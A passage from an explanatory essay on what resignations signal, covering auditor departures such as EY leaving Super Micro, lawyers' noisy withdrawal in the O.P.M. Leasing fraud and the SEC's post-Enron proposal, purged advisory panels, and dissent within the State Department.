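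The company has since expanded in both areas that had worried the board. It replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, which makes systems for detecting and stopping drones. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had resigned from the old board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. It is doubtful that he could have done more by staying on the board, given how Smith had treated its vote on drones.

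### When the government replaces the panel first

Unlike these advisers, the 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on vaccines, could not choose when to leave. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, removed all of them on 9 June 2025, saying that this would restore public trust, and named eight replacements two days later. The committee has more practical influence than most advisory bodies because once the CDC adopts one of its recommendations, most private insurers have to cover the vaccine in full.

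A minister who dismisses a whole panel loses the old members' endorsement but gains the endorsement of the replacements he chooses. In December 2025, when the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, several of its senior officials had already resigned, but it could cite a vote of its official advisers. If the 17 members had resigned together in May 2025, they would have drawn attention to their objections sooner, but they would also have given Kennedy the vacancies he wanted. A joint resignation also gave O'Keefe vacancies to fill in 2003, but the members of NASA's panel wanted him to have them.

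In January 2026 the CDC went further and cut its vaccine recommendations for all children from 17 diseases to 11, without asking even the new committee to vote first. Two months later, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, a federal judge in Boston suspended the new schedule and the appointments of most of the committee's new members. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the law that requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced. The groups could sue because Congress had set rules for how officials choose their advisers, whereas Britain's Parliament had removed such rules for its drugs council in 2011.

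The Academy had meanwhile published its own vaccine schedule, which doctors who distrusted the new panel could follow instead. The Academy was better placed than Nutt's committee to offer a substitute because most American paediatricians already belonged to it.

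## What does an auditor's resignation tell investors?

A company listed on an American stock exchange can't carry on for long without an auditor, whereas the FDA and the British government could after some of their expert advisers resigned. The company has to publish annual accounts that an independent accounting firm has examined, and if the firm resigns, the company has to tell the public within days.

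An auditor tests samples of a company's transactions and controls, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present its finances. It can't observe everything, so it asks managers to confirm some facts in writing, such as that they have disclosed every deal with a relative's business. An auditor that no longer believes these confirmations often can't finish the audit. Without an opinion, the company can't file a complete annual report, and the stock exchange can eventually remove its shares.

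A company whose auditor resigns can't replace the signature as quickly as Thiokol did, when another manager signed within an hour of Allan McDonald's refusal. A new auditor has to be registered with a regulator, carry out its own audit and take legal responsibility for its opinion. Under the guidance in the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Financial Reporting Manual*, companies can't put a firm's reports in new filings after the firm loses its registration, even if it wrote them while registered. Another firm generally has to audit the same accounts again.

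### What the company must disclose

An American company that loses its auditor must report it within four business days on Form 8-K, which companies use for important news that can't wait for the next regular report. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, warns that this deadline applies even if the company could include the news in an annual report due within days.

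The company must say whether the auditor resigned and describe any disagreements or "reportable events" in its last two financial years and the months since. A disagreement is a dispute over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if the two sides had not settled it. A reportable event can occur without a dispute, for example when the auditor tells the company that its controls are too weak to produce reliable accounts, or that the auditor can no longer rely on what managers say.

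The company writes this account and has a motive to make the departure sound routine. Under SEC staff guidance, the company must ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the account, and should report it if the auditor refuses. This makes an outright lie risky. But if there was no disagreement or reportable event, the company can announce the resignation without explaining it.

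The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* sets out a separate procedure for suspected illegal acts. Auditors must look for any that would materially affect the accounts. An auditor that finds signs of one must inform management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must report its conclusions to the whole board if the act is material, senior managers have not dealt with it, and their failure would justify resigning or qualifying the audit opinion. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.

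If the auditor doesn't receive a copy of the company's notice to the SEC, it must resign or send the SEC its own report. An auditor that resigns must still send the report within one business day, according to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms*. The law protects the firm from private lawsuits over the report, and the SEC can seek penalties if the firm doesn't send one. Lawyers have stricter confidentiality duties and usually have much less freedom to report a client.

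Auditors rarely reach the point where a company's ignored illegal acts must be reported to the SEC. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of a 2025 notice, puts the SEC's estimate of the total reporting burden at five hours a year. One possible reason is that most boards act before they have to notify anyone. Another is that auditors leave while they have only doubts, before they reach a conclusion they would have to report.

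### Britain's rule, and the rule for directors

In Britain, the auditor rather than the company writes the explanation. The *Companies Act 2006* requires the departing auditor of a "public interest company", which includes listed companies, to send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving, whatever they are. Auditors of other companies can sometimes leave without giving one, for instance at the end of a private company's normal appointment period. The previous law, from 1985, let auditors decide whether anything was worth reporting.

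The company has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, or to ask a court for permission not to. The auditor must send a copy to the companies registrar unless it learns of a court application within 21 days. It must also send one to the audit regulator at the outset, and failing to do so is an offence. Although auditors have a duty to give reasons, the British accountants' body ICAEW has published advice on making these statements more informative, which suggests that some auditors explain very little.

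American companies must also report when a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. They have to describe the circumstances, publish any letter the director wrote about them, and give the director a chance to respond. But the rule covers only disagreements that an executive knows about, so a director who objects privately and blames other commitments can still leave without the company disclosing the disagreement. The law firm Sidley cites SEC guidance that the duty to report a departure begins when the company receives notice of a decision, not when someone is considering it. So directors can threaten to resign, and even win the argument, without investors hearing about it.

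### How share prices respond

Researchers measure investors' response by comparing the return on a company's shares with the return they would expect given the wider market's movement. If a share normally moves in line with the market but falls 4 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent, its "abnormal return" is minus 3 per cent. Adding up these differences over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

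*Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* covers 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, and 118 of the companies involved disclosed a reportable event. The cumulative abnormal return around these disclosures was minus 2.75 per cent over three days and minus 5.53 per cent over seven. The result held after the researchers accounted for resignations and disagreements disclosed at the same time, so investors seem to have responded to the reportable events.

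A resignation appears to tell investors much less when the auditor gives no reason. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* examines 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. About a quarter came with a disclosed disagreement over accounting or internal controls, and those companies' shares fell abnormally. The rest were unexplained, and the researchers found that they had no effect on share prices. Investors may have assumed that most of these auditors left for ordinary commercial reasons, or may already have known about the companies' problems.

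More recent work supports the second possibility. In *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, Choi, Mande and Son (2019) tracked share prices over a longer period and found that they began to fall 60 days before the announcement and continued to fall for at least 30 days after it. A study of only a few days would miss most of this. But the longer the period, the harder it is to attribute the fall to the resignation, because a failing business can drive away both investors and auditors.

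Researchers can't easily test whether the stated reasons are candid, because they would have to learn the real ones from another source. Timing provides some indirect evidence. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* looks at changes of auditor from 2003 to 2014. It classes a change as planned if it came after the audit report but before the shareholders' meeting, and as abrupt otherwise. Abrupt changes were more likely to be resignations and were more strongly linked to signs of risk at the company. A 2015 conference paper, *Market Reaction to Deteriorating Auditor-Client Relationships*, found that the market penalises companies whose auditors leave late in the audit year. Neither result shows that anyone gave a false reason, but they do suggest that an unexplained departure halfway through an audit deserves more suspicion than one just after it.

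### How much should a resignation raise suspicion?

How much an auditor's resignation tells investors depends largely on how often auditors leave honest companies. They may leave because a client won't pay a higher fee, or because they fear being sued if it fails.

Suppose, using invented numbers, 200 of 10,000 listed companies (2 per cent) have deliberately and seriously misstated their accounts. In one year, auditors resign from 40 of these 200 and from 196 of the 9,800 honest companies. An investor who knows only that an auditor has resigned should put the probability of misconduct at 40 in 236, or about 17 per cent. This is more than eight times the original 2 per cent, but the company is still probably honest.

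Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of misconduct after some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if there is misconduct. The starting odds here are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A resignation is ten times more likely at a dishonest company, 20 per cent against 2 per cent, so the new odds are 10 to 49. If auditors instead resigned from 980 of the 9,800 honest companies, a resignation would be only twice as likely at a dishonest company, and it would raise the probability of misconduct from 2 per cent to only about 4 per cent.

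An auditor's stated reason for resigning can matter more than the resignation itself. In the original example, suppose that 20 of the 40 auditors leaving dishonest companies say they can't rely on management, while only 4 of the 196 leaving honest ones say so. The probability of misconduct is then 20 in 24, or 83 per cent, if an auditor resigns with such a statement, and 20 in 212, or about 9 per cent, if the auditor resigns without one.

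The calculation also assumes that investors don't already know what made the auditor leave. If a newspaper exposes a fraud and the auditor then resigns over the article, investors learn little from the resignation.

*Auditor Resignation and Firm Ownership Structure*, which covers American resignations from 2004 to 2008, found that auditors resigned less often from family firms than from others, unless a descendant of the founder was in charge. A resignation from a family firm run by its founder is therefore relatively unusual, but the finding doesn't show how many of those firms had done anything wrong.

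### Ernst & Young leaves Super Micro

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers for AI data centres. Charles Liang, a co-founder, runs it and sits on the board with his wife, Sara Liu. In 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle SEC charges of recording revenue improperly. Ernst & Young (EY) became its auditor in 2023.

According to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, EY raised concerns about transparency and financial controls in July 2024, and the board later commissioned a review. In August the investment firm Hindenburg Research, which was betting on a fall in the share price, accused Super Micro of manipulating its accounts. The company then postponed its annual report. Because EY had raised its concerns before Hindenburg published, bad publicity alone does not explain its resignation.

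EY resigned on 24 October, three weeks after hearing the review's interim findings. Super Micro disclosed this on 30 October, the last day the rules allowed. Saleem, in *NVIDIA's Major Customer*, quotes EY's letter as saying that new information had left it unable "to rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations". EY also said it was unwilling to be associated with the accounts. Both statements closely follow the SEC's definition of a reportable event, so the language was more standard than it sounded. But EY said it could not rely on the audit committee either, whose independent directors were supposed to supervise management on behalf of shareholders.

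EY did not identify a false figure. It was carrying out its first audit of Super Micro and had not yet issued a report, so it had no earlier opinion to defend or withdraw. Super Micro said it disagreed with the decision to resign and did not expect to restate any results. EY replied in a letter, as the SEC's rules provide, that it agreed with only parts of the company's account, according to Wallstreetcn's *Super Micro Computer plummets 34% as Ernst & Young resigns as auditor* (2024).

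The shares fell 33 per cent that day, about twelve times the average three-day fall after reportable events in the 1990s. Investors were probably reacting to more than fear of fraud, because Super Micro now had no auditor and its annual report was overdue. A week later the company announced that the review had found no evidence of fraud, but could not say when it would file its annual report. The shares fell more than 27 per cent in response, according to Capital Brief's *Super Micro shares tumble on governance uncertainty*. Investors may have distrusted the finding or cared more about when they would see audited accounts.

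Super Micro took less than four weeks to replace EY. Fortune (2024) reported on 18 November that the company had hired BDO, another large firm. The special committee in charge of the review finished in December, after examining more than nine million documents and interviewing 68 people. It found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by management, and Tech Monitor reported that the shares rose 29 per cent.

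The review did find that Super Micro had not told EY about a consulting arrangement with a former chief financial officer, which bore directly on EY's complaint (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*). The committee held the current finance chief, David Weigand, responsible for this and other lapses, and the company promised to replace him.

Super Micro filed its overdue reports in February 2025 without restating any earlier accounts, according to its announcement (Supermicro, 2025). BDO concluded that the 2024 accounts were fair in all material respects, but that the company's internal controls were not effective. CFO Dive reported that the shares closed at $51.11 the next day, roughly their price before investors learned that EY had resigned.

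An investor who had taken EY's letter as strong evidence of false accounts should have become less confident by then. In the invented example, 24 companies lost auditors that said they couldn't rely on management, and 20 of the 24 were dishonest. Suppose new auditors later approve the accounts of all four honest companies and of four dishonest ones that fool them. Approval then lowers the probability that a company is dishonest from 83 per cent to 50.

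### The smuggling case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted American AI technology to China. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), an investors' lawsuit, quotes the Justice Department as saying the scheme enabled about $2.5 billion in server sales between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators deceived officials by setting out thousands of dummy servers in place of the ones they had shipped. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

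Liaw had left Super Micro in 2018, during an earlier accounting investigation. He returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, ten months before EY resigned. The 2024 review covered two relevant subjects, export controls and the rehiring of people who had left after the earlier investigation, but found no misconduct. Part of the alleged scheme may have taken place after the review ended.

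The charges make EY's doubts about the company's integrity look more reasonable, but they don't show that EY knew about any smuggling. They are also little evidence that the accounts were wrong, since a company can record an illegal sale at the correct price. The independent directors ordered a second investigation, which ended in August. According to Supermicro (2026), it found no evidence that earlier accounts were unreliable or that any "current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. That wording excludes Liaw, who had resigned after his arrest. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of others, not every sale of restricted products.

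Super Micro replaced Weigand in October 2026, almost two years after promising to. By then, Gerut reports, the company had received a grand jury subpoena covering its compliance programme and internal controls, along with subpoenas and inquiries from the SEC, the Commerce Department and foreign authorities. These investigations could still show whether managers misled EY in 2024 about anything more serious than a consulting arrangement.

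## What may a lawyer reveal by withdrawing from a client?

Unlike an auditor, a lawyer who leaves because she no longer trusts a client usually can't say so publicly. Lawyers must keep confidential nearly everything they learn while working for a client. They also must not help a client commit a crime or fraud. A lawyer who discovers that a client has used her work to deceive a bank can stop helping by leaving, but she may not be free to warn the bank.

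*The Degree of Harm* (2024) argues that the profession's rules give lawyers little guidance on which duty comes first when duties conflict, and that withdrawing doesn't always solve the problem because the misconduct stays confidential. A noisy withdrawal, in which the lawyer leaves and disowns earlier documents without saying why, is a compromise.

### What the Model Rules require and allow

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of American lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind lawyers only where a state adopts them, and many states change the wording. A lawyer who suspects a client of fraud would apply them in roughly this order:

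1. She finds out what is happening. In August 2023 the ABA amended Rule 1.16 to say that a lawyer must "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances" before taking on a client and while the work continues, according to the American Bar Association's *Revised Resolution 100* (2023). This makes it harder to avoid the problem by not asking.
2. If her client is a company, she reports upwards. Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer who knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to injure it seriously must normally tell a higher authority, and if necessary the board.
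3. She decides whether to leave. She must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the profession's rules. A report by the D.C. Bar (2026) sets out newer wording that specifically covers a client who "persists in using the lawyer's services to commit or further a crime or fraud". She may also withdraw if she reasonably believes that the client is using her services for something criminal or fraudulent, even if she isn't sure. In a court case she usually needs the judge's permission.
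4. She considers telling outsiders. Rule 1.6 lets her reveal what is necessary to prevent or repair serious financial injury from a client's crime or fraud, but only if the client used her services to commit it (the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Great Debates* (2020) reproduces the text). She may also speak to prevent reasonably certain death or serious physical harm. If a company's board fails to deal with a clear violation, Rule 1.13 lets her disclose enough to protect the company itself.

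The Model Rules permit these disclosures but do not require them. The ABA's governing body accepted the financial exception only in 2003, after a series of corporate scandals. It had rejected two similar provisions in February 1983 after a heated debate (Krach, 1987, *The Client-Fraud Dilemma*).

Two recent ABA opinions clarify how a lawyer may leave a client. One of them, Formal Opinion 516 (April 2025), covers cases where the lawyer needs no reason to leave because leaving does the client no material harm. According to OBLIC's *ABA Opinion 516* (2025), the lawyer's motive is irrelevant. A lawyer can therefore resign purely in protest in these cases.

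Formal Opinion 519, from December 2025, covers lawyers who need a judge's permission to withdraw. They can't describe the client's conduct in the request unless the client agrees or an exception applies. *ABA Ethics Opinion* (2025) says they should reveal only what is reasonably necessary, under seal if possible, even if the judge may then refuse the request. It also mentions a Tennessee lawyer who included a collection of emails in a request to withdraw from a divorce case. The state's supreme court upheld his suspension in 2025.

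### Disowning an earlier opinion

*‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client’s Fraud* (Daly, 2000) gives an example based on a 1992 ABA opinion. A company wants a bank loan, and its lawyer writes to the bank that the company's contracts with its customers are legally enforceable. She later learns that some of the contracts had been altered before she saw them. The company admits this but refuses to tell the bank.

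The ABA's ethics committee concluded that in some circumstances the lawyer could withdraw her letter. She would not mention the altered contracts. But lawyers rarely withdraw such letters, so the bank would have good reason to re-examine the contracts before lending more. Withdrawing a letter can therefore reveal much of what the lawyer is supposed to keep confidential, and the committee's opinion drew a vigorous dissent. The ABA's comments on its rules now recognise the practice.

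A lawyer can make a noisy withdrawal only if an outsider has relied on her work. A lawyer who gave only private advice has nothing to disown. New York's rules at the time also required the lawyer to believe that the bank was still relying on the letter, and just asking the bank might have made it suspicious. If the lawyer disowned the letter and turned out to be wrong about the fraud, the client could sue her.

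Daly knew of no reported court case applying New York's provision and few anecdotes about lawyers using it. The risks may have put lawyers off. Lawyers may also have persuaded clients to stop by threatening to withdraw a letter, in which case nobody outside would have heard.

### How O.P.M. Leasing kept borrowing

Mordecai Weissman founded O.P.M. Leasing Services in New York in 1970. It bought computers with borrowed money, leased them to large companies, and used the leases as security for more loans. Weissman and his partner, Myron Goodman, pledged the same computers for several loans at once. When the business deteriorated in 1979, they began forging documents on a large scale, mostly for leases with the aerospace company Rockwell International.

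The law firm Singer Hutner had represented O.P.M. since 1971 and wrote opinion letters that lenders relied on. O.P.M. provided more than 60 per cent of the firm's revenue, and one of the firm's lawyers sat on O.P.M.'s board. The trustee who investigated the bankruptcy believed that this lawyer had been at least a reluctant participant in the fraud.

On 12 June 1980 Goodman told the firm that he might have carried out "wrongful transactions". He refused to explain unless the firm promised complete confidentiality, which it could not do because it also represented Weissman and the company. O.P.M.'s accountant then told the lawyers that there had been a multimillion-dollar fraud, that the firm had unknowingly helped by writing letters based on false documents, and that O.P.M. probably couldn't survive without more fraud.

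Singer Hutner hired two legal ethics experts, Joseph McLaughlin and Henry Putzel. They advised that the firm could keep representing O.P.M. if Goodman assured it that the fraud had stopped, and that it had no right to reveal past fraud. As a precaution, O.P.M. would certify in writing that each new deal was genuine. This safeguard was weak because it relied on the word of the man who had deceived the firm. According to Krach, O.P.M. obtained another $70 million with fraudulent leases after June.

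The firm voted to withdraw in September 1980. When people asked why, it said that it and O.P.M. had agreed to part. Putzel advised one partner not to warn even a close friend about O.P.M. O.P.M. then hired another law firm, which knew nothing of the fraud. Quimbee's *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc*, a summary of the case, reports that the new firm helped to close six more fraudulent deals, which brought in over $15 million.

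O.P.M. filed for bankruptcy in March 1981. According to Krach, it had borrowed more than $196 million on fraudulent leases, while The New York Times Magazine's *Ethics and The Law* reports that Goodman and Weissman pleaded guilty to defrauding lenders of more than $210 million. Goodman was sentenced to 12 years and Weissman to 10. Lenders also sued Singer Hutner.

MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history* says that the fraud became impossible to hide once the law firm had resigned. O.P.M. did collapse within about six months, but it closed six more deals after the resignation, which it could hardly have done if the resignation had alerted lenders. Putzel maintained that the advice he and McLaughlin gave was correct given what they knew. The trustee accepted that they had given it in good faith, but called it "the worst possible advice" for everyone concerned, including Singer Hutner.

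Singer Hutner did more damage by continuing to act for Goodman after his confession than by withdrawing silently. Most of the later fraud took place while the firm was still acting for him, even if the $70 million includes the $15 million that O.P.M. borrowed with its new lawyers' help. If the firm had left in June and disowned its letters, lenders would have had reason to check the leases with Rockwell. But if it had given the same bland explanation then, O.P.M. might just have found new lawyers three months sooner.

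Under today's Model Rules, Singer Hutner could probably have warned the lenders, because O.P.M. had used the firm's letters to deceive them. But the rules wouldn't have required a warning, and the firm had a strong reason not to give one because it depended on O.P.M. for most of its income. The new lawyers might not have learned more by asking, either. According to the abstract of Formal Opinion 520, quoted by bernabepr (2026) in *ABA Publishes a new Ethics Opinion*, a lawyer must sometimes answer a successor's questions when this is necessary to protect the client's interests, but that duty isn't meant to protect other people from the client.

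### The SEC's proposal after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. The following year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies in dealings with the agency, including a rule on reporting upwards inside the company. The SEC's first draft, in November 2002, went further and would have made noisy withdrawal compulsory in some cases.

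The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) sets out the proposal. The proposal applied to a lawyer who had reported evidence of a serious violation, received no appropriate response, and reasonably believed the violation was continuing or about to happen and would probably cause substantial financial injury. An outside lawyer would have had to withdraw, tell the SEC within one business day that she had withdrawn for "professional considerations", and disown any document she had helped prepare that might be misleading. A lawyer employed by the company could have kept her job but would have had to disown any such documents. If the violation was over, these steps would have been optional.

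The draft also addressed the problem O.P.M.'s second law firm had faced. It would have required a company's chief legal officer to tell the replacement lawyer that the previous one had left because of professional considerations.

More commenters opposed the proposal than supported it. Some argued that Congress hadn't given the SEC the power to require noisy withdrawal, or that the rule would conflict with state ethics rules and other countries' laws. The New York City Bar wanted to see first whether reporting upwards worked. It also objected that lawyers have a different relationship with their clients than auditors do, and that an agency that prosecutes companies should not regulate the lawyers who defend them. The most practical objection was that managers would keep lawyers out of meetings where violations might come up.

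Three law professors, Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), replied that the proposal was less radical than it sounded. Every state already required lawyers to withdraw if staying would assist a crime or fraud, and nearly every state allowed them to do it noisily. The professors expected compulsory noisy withdrawal to matter mostly as a threat, because directors would stop the illegal conduct before their lawyers had to leave noisily, but could carry on if they knew the lawyers could only leave quietly. The professors also wanted to require replacement lawyers to ask about earlier reports, so that they wouldn't depend on the company to tell them.

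In January 2003 the SEC adopted the rule on reporting upwards. A lawyer must report evidence of a serious violation to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must then report it to the board or one of its committees. A company can instead set up a special committee of independent directors to receive such reports. The SEC also allowed lawyers to give it confidential information to prevent a serious violation, but did not require them to.

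The SEC put off the decision on noisy withdrawal and suggested an alternative. The lawyer would still have to leave, but she would notify only the company, which would then have two business days to report her notice publicly. If it didn't, she could tell the SEC herself. This would have avoided making lawyers report on their own clients. The public report would also have reached investors directly, whereas under the first version the lawyer notified only the SEC. But a lawyer would have had to leave only if she concluded there was "substantial evidence" of a continuing or imminent violation, a stricter test than in the first version. The SEC also asked whether a company should be able to stay silent if its independent directors decided that the lawyer had acted unreasonably, which would have let the board suppress a warning about its own response.

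The SEC did not adopt either version. To calculate paperwork, it had estimated that lawyers and companies would make about ten disclosures a year, among some 18,200 companies. If that rough estimate was about right, such a notice would have been rare enough for investors to take very seriously.

### Would clients tell their lawyers less?

The case for confidentiality is that clients who trust their lawyers will tell them what they are planning, and the lawyers can then talk them out of anything illegal. The ABA's comment on Rule 1.6, quoted by the law firm McGuireWoods, says lawyers know from experience that "almost all clients follow the advice given". If that is true, a compulsory signal would add little and could do a lot of damage.

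Suppose 100 managers are planning frauds, and 60 of them tell their lawyers. The lawyers persuade 40 to stop and silently leave the other 20, who carry on. If a compulsory notice would stop those 20 too, it prevents more fraud as long as more than 40 managers still confide in their lawyers. But if the lawyers were already persuading 57 of the 60, the notice would lead to more fraud once just four managers stopped confiding.

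Nobody who commented on either side seems to have had such figures. Both sides can cite Goodman's behaviour. He withheld information when Singer Hutner refused to promise complete confidentiality. But he lied to the firm throughout the summer, while it was keeping his secrets, and it learned the most important facts from his accountant. Managers who keep lawyers out of meetings can't stop them from hearing about a fraud from someone else.

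A compulsory notice also gives the lawyer power over a client who honestly disagrees with her about the law. Krach says this reduces the client's autonomy, because even a client who expects to win in court may give in to avoid the cost of a prosecution. The SEC's rules partly address this problem, because a company can respond appropriately to a lawyer's report by having a lawyer put forward a reasonable defence, if the board agrees.

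Krach also distinguishes lawyers who defend a client in court from those who advise on future business. In court, an opponent can challenge what the lawyer presents, and a judge decides. No opponent or judge checks the documents a lawyer prepares for investors or the letters she writes to a bank, so the people who receive them have to rely on her good faith. The argument for a compulsory signal is therefore much stronger when a lawyer's own work has misled someone than when she only knows that the client has done wrong.

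## How do institutions absorb a resignation?

When the law firm Singer Hutner left O.P.M. Leasing, it gave a bland explanation, O.P.M. hired new lawyers, and the fraud continued. An institution absorbs a resignation when it carries on as before. This doesn't have to be deliberate, since managers would fill a vacancy whatever its cause.

The simplest way to absorb a resignation is to replace the person who resigned. Robert Bork's two superiors resigned rather than fire the Watergate special prosecutor, and Bork then fired him. A successor usually knows why the post is vacant and takes it anyway, so replacement tends to leave less opposition inside the institution than before.

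When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, security officials forbade him to tell colleagues his reasons, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. Such silence keeps an objection from people who might act on it, and OpenAI once required it in exit agreements. A personal explanation gives people a reason not to ask, and it is hard to disprove because it is often partly true, as Rotblat's was. The person leaving may also prefer to give one, since American officials who protested publicly rarely returned to government.

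Questioning the motives of someone who resigns shifts attention from the claim to the person, as when Donald Trump called Joe Kent "weak on security" after Kent resigned over the war on Iran. Motives are relevant when outsiders have to take a claim on trust, but questioning them doesn't answer an argument that anyone can check.

Managers can also reassign critics who stay, leaving them with less influence. After Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly testified about the Challenger disaster, Thiokol took away McDonald's staff and kept Boisjoly away from NASA, where his knowledge would have been most useful.

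If most of an advisory body resigns, the institution can set up a new one, as Axon did when it replaced its AI ethics board with a new advisory council. The institution then appears to have independent advice again, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the new advisers will be harder to ignore than the old ones.

A limited reform can satisfy the people who objected while leaving most of the disputed activity in place. For example, after officials threatened to resign in 2004, the collection of internet records continued under a new legal theory.

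### James Thomson on Vietnam

An institution can also absorb an objection before anyone resigns. Thomson (1968), who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966, described this from experience in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* He asked why so few people had stopped able officials from escalating the war. Part of his answer was that senior generalists shut out the real experts as the issue became more sensitive, and that "can-do guys" replaced specialists who had grown pessimistic. He called what happened to the doubters who stayed involved the "domestication of dissenters".

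Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, and the escalation of the war went ahead. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson, whose own boss called him his "favorite dove", admitted that this had given him a sense of dignity and acceptance. Hirschman noted that colleagues could discount the predictable objections of such official dissenters in advance.

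Officials also used the doubters to promote the policy. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for the war, because officials thought a doubter would be good at soothing doubtful intellectuals. In 1965 Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

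Thomson's other idea was the "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stay silent now so that people will listen to them later. Suppose an official who objects loudly has a 20 per cent chance of changing a decision but loses all his influence afterwards. If he keeps quiet, he has a 5 per cent chance of improving each of ten later, equally important decisions. Silence looks better, because on average it improves half a decision instead of a fifth of one. But this assumes that he will speak up about those later decisions. If he keeps quiet then too, to protect his influence over the decisions after that, he has given up the 20 per cent chance for nothing.

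This is one participant's account. Thomson also blamed exhaustion, wishful thinking and the purge of China experts in the 1950s, so bolder dissenters might have changed little. He conceded that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

### When staying worked

Johnson could listen to Ball and ignore him with almost no consequences. Staying has worked better for people whom their superiors could not ignore so easily. In 2004 James Comey withheld a certification that the president wanted, and in 2022 two Boeing engineers could refuse to approve calculations because the Federal Aviation Administration backed them.

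Other people have succeeded by argument alone, though usually on narrower questions. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes a 2013 message in which the diplomat David Holmes wrote that overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan were making American diplomacy less effective. According to the citation for an award he later received, his message led the State Department's leaders to reassess how they organised the work. Also in 2013, José Garzón complained that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) employed too few Hispanic people. The agency found that requiring a master's degree screened out a disproportionate number of minority applicants, and it changed its hiring standards.

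Neither man was asking his superiors to abandon a policy they had staked their reputations on. In *Resign or Remain*, Downes (2024), who spent 35 years as an American diplomat, similarly writes that formal dissent has occasionally changed the State Department's internal rules and procedures, but rarely its major policies. He is just as doubtful about resigning, and regards Bosnia as an unusual case in which resignations contributed to a change.

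### The State Department's duty to reply

Holmes used the State Department's Dissent Channel, which grew out of the war Thomson described. More than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, and someone leaked it. Berndt and Holzer report in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers. The department kept them, recognised a right to dissent in February 1971, and formally created the channel in April 1972.

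The U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998) requires the secretary's policy planning staff to pass each dissent message to the secretary and other senior officials, acknowledge it within two working days, and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals, but they don't oblige anyone to investigate the dispute or decide who is right. In 1971, an association of younger officers objected that the first procedures did not require the department to act on a dissent.

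The channel was partly a limited reform. William Macomber, who was in charge of the department's modernisation, called the right to dissent very important but said "we want to keep it in the house". The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration tried to improve its reputation by misrepresenting the channel to the public as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence over policy.

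Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel between 1972 and 2017. Joseph Cassidy used it about five years after the invasion of Iraq to challenge the embassy's political strategy there. He does not recall a formal reply. The Project On Government Oversight reports that he heard long afterwards that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". In 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a message against Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go".

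The ban on reprisals has been weak in practice. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

In March 2025 a group of diplomats and USAID officers sent a message opposing the dismantling of USAID, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026). The magazine credits them with prompting congressional inquiries, but the dismantling went ahead. One sender, Andrea Capellán, said the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed. Another, Eric Burkett, was proud of it "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

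Berndt and Holzer think critics underrate the channel. They say its messages have changed the timing of policies, brought other people into discussions, and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, so she has seen messages that outsiders haven't, but she also has a reason to defend it. The Congressional Research Service (2017) points out that the department doesn't publish the messages, which makes their broader effect on policy hard to judge.

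### A duty to resolve at the nuclear regulator and NASA

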